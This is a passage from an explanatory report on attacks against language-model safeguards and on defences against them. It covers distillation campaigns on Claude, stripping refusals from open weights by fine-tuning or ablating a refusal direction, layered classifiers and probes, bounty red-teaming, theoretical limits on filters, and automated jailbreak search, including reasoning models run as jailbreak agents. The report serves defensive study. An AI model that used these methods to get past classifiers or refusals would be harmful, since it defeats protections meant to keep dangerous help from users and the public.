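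Several of the campaigns tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to make Claude turn protected reasoning back into readable text.

Because each request in a distillation campaign can look harmless, Anthropic looks for thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. It also verifies some customers' identities and shows summaries instead of full reasoning. An advisory on Chinese distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could hurt honest customers who are flagged by mistake, since they would have no way of knowing their answers had been altered.

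### What the accused companies replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In September, Anthropic went on to accuse SenseTime of buying other people's saved conversations with Claude.

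Moonshot replied in July, after releasing Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited improvements in its design. The article also reports a partial concession from Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the release, that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

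Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside experts saw no evidence for the US charge and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Claude Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Fable 5 first launched on 9 June, and its release date has no bearing on whether Moonshot took data from older Claude models.

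China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in September. It argued that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This argument defends the technique but does not address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen payment details.

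Anthropic's accusations are specific, and it says it traced some of the accounts to named researchers. But the company competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for export controls on chips, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI supports the general charge and adds OpenAI, Google and xAI models to the list of targets. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. It is unclear how much the copying contributed to any particular Chinese model.

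### How little training removes refusals

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a task. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Some companies also offer fine-tuning of their closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how often models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own computers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers to which another AI model gave the highest harmfulness rating.

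| Harmful examples used in fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples weakened its refusals and cost less than 20 cents. Harmless examples also weakened refusals. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A company that fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions could therefore unintentionally make it less safe, and would notice only if it tested the refusals again.

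One likely reason is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The assistant complies in nearly all ordinary examples, so training on them makes compliant openings more likely in general.

### A direction for refusal

An attacker can also remove refusals from an open-weight model without further training. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point in space. A direction in that space often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the language of the text.

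*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that controls refusal in the internal activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Suppression barely changed most measures of general ability, though it made the models less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

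*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that several directions, not just one, can each control refusal. This makes little difference to someone trying to protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can still remove refusal and keep most of the model's knowledge. Models altered this way are also easy to find online, so a criminal does not need the skill to make one.

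### Why a developer cannot repair open weights

A company that runs its own model can respond to a new attack within days by retraining the model, adding a filter or closing accounts. These measures don't affect copies on other people's computers. If the developer releases a safer version, the old one still works, and people who have it have no reason to replace it. The developer also can't see how people use the copies, so it may never learn of an attack.

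This matters more as open-weight models improve. Kimi K3 was the first open model to top a public ranking for building web interfaces, ahead of closed competitors. Governments and companies disagree about whether such releases are worth the risk, but it is hard to dispute that any protection has to be in the parameters before release and withstand attempts to remove it through further training.

OpenAI tested for this risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and the company went ahead with the release. Such a test estimates the danger at the time of release and cannot account for better fine-tuning methods or tools that appear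 later.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the company can inspect the uploaded examples, reject harmful ones and test the finished model before anyone uses it. These checks stop the crudest attempts to remove safety training, but they don't help with the harmless examples that weakened refusals in 2023, because those contain nothing to reject.

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 on data in which every example looked innocuous. The resulting model passed ordinary safety tests but followed 99% of harmful requests written in a disguised form it had learned from the data. Neither checking the examples one by one nor testing the model with plain requests could reveal this behavior.

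Unlike the publisher of open weights, the company can still monitor how customers use a fine-tuned closed model and can withdraw it, because the model runs on the company's computers.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals or gaps in knowledge harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the parameters so that the attacks make little progress. This method resembles adversarial training for image classifiers and has a similar weakness. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such protections could fail after small changes to the attack, sometimes as minor as reordering the examples.

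A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else.

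The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Removing refusals recovers knowledge a model already has, but an attacker with a filtered model has to find the missing material and teach it, which takes more data, more computation and some idea of what to look for.

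Even so, 300 million tokens is a small fraction of the roughly 550 billion the models were originally trained on, and a well-funded group could use more. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. Filtering works best for knowledge that is rare and easy to separate from the rest of the training data. It would be much harder to apply to hacking, which depends on the same understanding of software that programmers want from a model.

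The most important limit of filtering training data is that the model can still explain and apply dangerous information that a user pastes in or that it finds through a search tool, such as a scientific paper. A model that reasons better will presumably do this better. Anthropic reported a related result from its own distillation research in 2026. A model trained on a frontier model's answers could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when those answers contained little about either subject. If general reasoning carries over to dangerous subjects this well, removing dangerous documents does less to prevent misuse of a strong model than of a weak one.

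## Defences around a deployed model and their costs

Each safeguard around a deployed model works from different information, and most have a price in extra computation, delay or refusals of harmless requests.

### One request, layer by layer

Someone who wants help purifying a restricted chemical might tell a chatbot that the question is research for a novel. The first obstacle is the model's refusal training. This defence takes the whole conversation into account, and it adds no computation because the same network generates both answers and refusals. But the fictional setting may be enough to get past it.

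Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured what each layer of Anthropic's defences contributed, using a sample of prompts people had written to attack them. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on one with it. Both rates are low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model that did not refuse gave little harmful detail.

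An input classifier is a separate model that reads the request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The classifier doesn't write the answer, so an attacker who persuades the main model to play a character does not automatically fool the classifier too. Adding an input classifier cut the attack success rate to 2%. But it can miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer, for instance when an attacker scatters pieces of a question through harmless-looking material and the main model puts them together.

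While the network processes the text, a probe can check its internal activity. Write *a*<sub>*t*</sub> for the numbers that the network has computed at token *t*. A simple probe calculates

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*w* · *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Averaging over several tokens keeps one odd word from setting off the alarm.

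Probes need very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with four billion parameters, takes about eight billion. Their probe caught almost as many attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

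Smaller experiments also suggest that jailbreaks produce recognisable internal activity. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) took a small Llama model without refusals and made it skip the layers where this activity was most distinctive. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. A company could hardly accept disrupting the other 6% of harmless prompts in a product with millions of users.

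Finally, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, using both an input and an output classifier reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%. An output classifier can detect recognisable instructions for purifying the chemical regardless of the novelist's story in the request. It can fail if the attacker gets the model to disguise the answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has also read the request.

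### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers because the training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry but prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or combine them with known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

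Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400).

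None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports. One report had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response.

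Many of the best attacks exploited the scoring. Some attackers replaced a dangerous question with a harmless-sounding one, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. The count of successful answers may therefore overstate how much useful help attackers obtained.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a more selective version focused on chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%.

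Anthropic's main results come from two different systems. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the version that refused almost half of all traffic, while the practical version had only automated tests. The extra refusals were also more noticeable for questions about chemistry, which the average over all conversations does not show.

### A cheaper successor

Further testing found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious breaks, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight. The attackers scattered their requests through harmless material or disguised the answers, which exploited the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers.

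Such tricks can also make the answer worse. When the researchers applied two of them to graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection, but the large difference between the two tricks suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less computation to check every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, which passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system used a weighted average of the two stages' scores to decide whether to refuse.

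| System | Serious breaks | Attempts by red-teamers | Computation (old pair = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The final system clearly uses less computation, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. If it had been as vulnerable as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious breaks on average, so finding one is little evidence of an improvement. The comparison is also weakened because the systems protected different Claude models and the test questions and rewards changed. According to a footnote,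 experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system with a small classifier as its first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The improvement appears smaller in their own newer tests, where the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two exchange-classifier designs before it.

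A two-stage defence depends on its first stage, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. The first version of the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* applied extra protection only to requests that a classifier rated as risky. The classifier rated 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic set its first stage to be over-cautious, which is acceptable because a false alarm there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks only whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology.

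### Breaking the layers in turn

Engineers often compare layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice is harmless if the next slice covers it. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% would get through all three. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time has a much easier task. Guessing the code of a lock with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9, may take 1,000 attempts, but it takes at most 30 if the lock shows when each dial is right.

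In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on an open-source system. They guarded the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with an input and an output classifier, both built from another open model, Gemma 2. They set the thresholds so strictly that the classifiers refused 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence far more than a real product could.

Three existing attacks had a 0% success rate against the combined defence on a set of unmistakably harmful requests. When the researchers attacked its layers one after another, the rate rose to 71%. An attack they prepared on a different system, without testing it on the target, reached 33%. The defence had looked perfect because none of the earlier attacks was designed to beat all its layers.

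These rates do not carry over directly to commercial systems, because the models were small and the output classifier read only finished answers. McKenzie and colleagues say their prepared attack would not have worked against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. But they also report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately.

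Developers should make all refusals look alike and even out response times, since differences in either can show attackers which layer blocked them. Developers should also avoid publishing their classifiers or closely related models, since attackers could practise on them.

Layers of defence help most when they fail on different requests. On one small model in *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, 73% of the harmful requests that got past one input defence also got past another. Adding a check on the answer helped more than adding a second input defence. Still, an attacker with ten attempts per request got past the full system on 45.0% of harmful requests with one model and 11.7% with the other. The system also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones by 10 to 18 percentage points. Anthropic also found a benefit from combining different kinds of defence. A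 probe and a separate classifier together caught more attacks than two separate classifiers did.

### Watching more than one request

If the supposed novelist's question gets past every check, the company may still find it later. Monitoring programs can search stored conversations and connect requests that look harmless individually, such as the subtasks that the Hephaestus hackers gave to different agents. Monitoring can't take back an answer already given, but it can prevent the next one. It also covers only one company's service, so someone who spreads the questions across several companies' chatbots leaves no complete record with any of them.

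In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. UK AISI concluded that better classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. A safeguard that assesses each exchange separately doesn't consider how many of an account's earlier attempts were blocked.

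The natural response to a suspicious pattern is to close the account. In the test of OpenAI's classifier, UK AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it acknowledges that repeated alarms would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The test therefore measured how the classifier performed without account bans, a defence that most attackers face.

Bans work only to the extent that the company can keep banned users from returning. The distillation campaigns against Claude used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a well-funded attacker could presumably replace banned accounts by buying new ones. A ban is a greater obstacle for an individual who has to supply another phone number and payment card each time.

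### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones will flag 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
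| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only about one flag in 51 is correct, because there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the classifier flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to reduce that rate to about 0.01%.

The company chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a request. Suppose it lowers the threshold to catch the one harmful request that got through, and the classifier then flags 2% of harmless requests. False alarms rise from about 5,000 to about 20,000, so the company refuses about 15,000 more harmless requests to catch one more harmful one. Whether that is reasonable depends on the harm. Refusing that many would be absurd if the harmful request was for an insulting poem, but it might be worthwhile if the request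 was for a usable plan to start an epidemic.

Combining flags by account can reduce the problem, but its benefit is limited because false alarms are not random. If they were, a harmless user who sent 20 requests would get three or more flags only about once in 7,500 cases, whereas a persistent attacker would soon get more than that. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may be flagged as often as an attacker, so an automatic ban could fall on the people whose work most resembles misuse.

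### The safety margin and who pays for it

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this zone the "safety margin". When it redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic said it had made the margin for this model much larger than in any earlier launch.

The four categories that Anthropic uses for cybersecurity show where the margin falls.

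| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malicious software | Allow, with occasional false alarms |

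Anthropic says it blocks low-risk requests in order to let through as few high-risk ones as possible. This mainly burdens people who have done nothing wrong, especially those whose legitimate work resembles an attack. A security specialist may be refused help with a routine scan, while someone planning a holiday will probably never notice the classifier.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the burden of Fable 5's safeguards was uneven. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. The drop overstates the loss for an ordinary user, who would often have received an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In a test of agents, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while 17.6% of those that safeguards passed to Opus 4.8 were completed.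 The two groups of tasks may not have been equally difficult.

Users can't allow for a safeguard they don't know about. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against its use in developing other frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that after protests from open-source researchers and AI safety experts, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguards visible. The company also warned that users might encounter more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

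Giving verified users wider access could help the people these defences burden most. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check a claim of permission any better than the model can. A company could instead confirm a customer's identity and employer outside the chat, where they would be harder to fake than the one-sentence claims in the Talos records.

Anthropic said that it would keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it had better controls to limit access to "known good actors". If access depended on verification, independent researchers and students might struggle to prove that they are trustworthy. Verified accounts would still need monitoring, because employees can misuse their access and a thief who takes over an account gets its privileges.

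### What theory rules out

Several mathematical results limit what refusal training and filters can guarantee. How far each result applies to real systems depends on its assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, deal with refusal training and similar methods. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

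P = *α* P₋ + (1 − *α*) P₊.

Training makes *α*, the initial weight of the bad part, very small. But text in a prompt can act as evidence about which part is speaking, and each sentence typical of the bad part raises its weight. Let *β* be the minimum average strength of this evidence per sentence. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

(1/*β*) (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour to within *ε* of the bad part's level. Their experiments with Llama models suggested that log 1/*α* was between 18 and 30 and *β* between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 10, and *ε* = 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of *α*.

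The proof requires the bad part to stay bad whatever the prompt contains, and the model to shift its weight between the parts as evidence accumulates. A model that ignored suspicious sentences, or could return to good behaviour halfway through, might not meet these conditions. The researchers could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. The theorem also covers only the model, so a classifier might still flag a prompt that changes the model's behaviour.

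*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins its discussion of filters with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but recognising malicious software is hard in practice too.

A further argument against output filters also covers answers of limited length. Suppose that a model can encode its answer in any way the user specifies, and that the filter sees only the encoded answer. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded version of a prohibited one, so the filter can rule out prohibited content only by blocking everything. This argument depends on the model encoding text reliably. It does not directly apply to an exchange classifier, which also sees the user's instructions, and it does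 not address probes.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone can get around even a filter that judges every text correctly, by requesting permitted parts in separate conversations and assembling them into a prohibited whole. The attacker has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, so this method helps an expert more than a beginner. The researchers conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

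*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. If such puzzles exist, a harmful instruction can be hidden in a prompt so that some language model could uncover it, but no much faster filter could tell the prompt from an innocent one. This is a serious concern for real products, because their classifiers are usually smaller than the main model to save money.

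The result shows only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. They prove a similar limit for filters on answers, even for filters with more computing power than the model. In that proof, they construct the standard of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard directly.

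They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. Probes have that access, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they work either. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which attackers evaded this kind of monitoring too.

### Why imperfect defences can still help

The theorems rule out certain guarantees, but a defence can be useful without one. No safe is impossible to open, so banks choose one that takes a burglar longer to open than the police take to arrive. A language model's defences can similarly be judged by how much skill, time and money an attack takes, whether the company notices it, and whether the resulting answer is accurate enough to use. The theorems don't provide realistic estimates of the skill, time or money required.

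Whether a safeguard works also depends on the attacker. Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop people with limited skill and time. UK AISI needed months of research to develop its attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with help. A safeguard that fails against specialists can still stop someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum.

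Partial protection may be especially valuable when a dangerous project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs ten such answers and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only about 0.6% of the time. In practice, the chances are probably not independent, because a method that works for one question often works for the next. A universal jailbreak could supply most of the answers at once, which is why Anthropic focused its tests on finding one.

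## Measuring how hard a model is to break

The usual measure of a model's resistance is the attack success rate, but the same model can score from 0% to 100% depending on the test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request at first, but three simple attacks each got answers to at least 98% of the requests in every domain.

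The quickest attack took about 15 minutes. It reused a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an older DeepSeek model, and the jailbreak still worked unchanged. An attack using a false claim of authority took 45 minutes, and one that wrote the beginning of the model's answer took 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

### What the rate depends on

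Models are much better protected against some harmful requests than others. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at UK AISI, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers concentrate their defenses on a few dangerous subjects, so a new model can do well in its developer's published tests while users are already posting toxic answers from it.

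The quality of the test requests matters too. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, wrote their own requests because established collections contained duplicates, nonsense and statements that asked for nothing. Other requests are harmful only because they state a purpose. Someone who wants to buy a gun for a shooting can ask how to buy one without mentioning the shooting, so a model's answer to such a request proves little. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, asked outside experts to check half of their test requests for this problem.

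Researchers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so they leave the scoring to a program or another AI model, called a judge. Niloy and Rahaman tried a program that counted almost any answer as a success unless it contained a standard refusal phrase. By that count, attacks succeeded 40.8% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% of the time on the older Llama 3 8B. But the program recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals that used curly ones in words such as "can't". When a language model judged the same answers, the difference almost disappeared, with rates of 18.4% and 17.2%.

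Language models also make mistakes as judges. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where people saw none, and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks people found. The three models that Hagendorff and colleagues used as judges largely agreed on which answers were more harmful, but agreed only moderately on the exact scores. The exact scores matter because the study counted an answer as a success only if it got the highest score.

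A test may also cover the model alone or the whole system around it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening when its separate classifiers were off. Versions with the full safeguards refused all of them, so testing only the full system would not have revealed the weakness in the model itself. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

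Companies can also change their safeguards after release, so a published rate can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to the same 542 biology prompts over time. Most scores barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

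A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. In December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests closed models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models without outside classifiers, to reproduce what a motivated attacker could do.

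### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 90% after 2,300. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts may therefore fail against someone who keeps trying. Typing 1,000 prompts by hand would take days, but a program can send them in minutes.

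The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance of a break per attempt for recent models. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the chemical-weapons figures.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Chemical weapons, 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% |
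| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% |

A single attack attempt is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be above 98% for both models, so the difference would hardly matter to the attacker.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose half of the requests in a test have a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the other half have no chance. Putting the average, 0.5%, into the formula predicts success on more than 99% of requests after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because the requests with no chance never succeed.

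Similar prompts also tend to fail for the same reason, so an attacker who sends many small variations of one idea gets fewer independent chances than prompts sent. Timm and colleagues correct for this in one of their cost estimates by treating a model as easier to break if ten different techniques work on it than if ten versions of one technique do.

An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. A company that notices the attempts and closes the account can reduce the chance of success to zero. The formula is therefore most useful as a reminder that a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean a model is safe.

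Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan, which runs public contests with cash prizes, reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break models, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, averaging 133 breaks each. Because most participants never succeeded and a skilled minority succeeded many times, the 2.8% rate doesn't describe either group.

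### Automated search

A program can also search for a jailbreak by optimisation. It proposes an input, scores how close the model's response comes to what the attacker wants, keeps the higher-scoring inputs and repeats. The gradient attacks on image classifiers work the same way, but words are harder to adjust than pixels.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of open-weight models to find strings of text that made models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models. Finding one short string took roughly a quarter of a million queries, and the strings looked like gibberish, which a filter can detect.

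*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems by having another language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose after each refusal. This often succeeded within twenty queries. A simpler search can also work if the attacker can make many attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tried up to 10,000 random variations of each request and succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

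Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could run the whole attack. They gave four such models general instructions and left each to hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further help. They report that 68 of the 70 harmful requests in the test produced an answer with the highest harm score, an overall success rate of 97.14%.

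However, the overall rate counts a request as a success if any of the 36 combinations of attacker and target succeeded. The rates for individual targets ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The choice of attacker mattered almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, partly because it often revealed its plan to the target.

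The conversations made a difference. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than 4.28% of them. The targets date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models. But anyone with access to a capable reasoning model can try the method without special skill.

### Attacks designed for the defence

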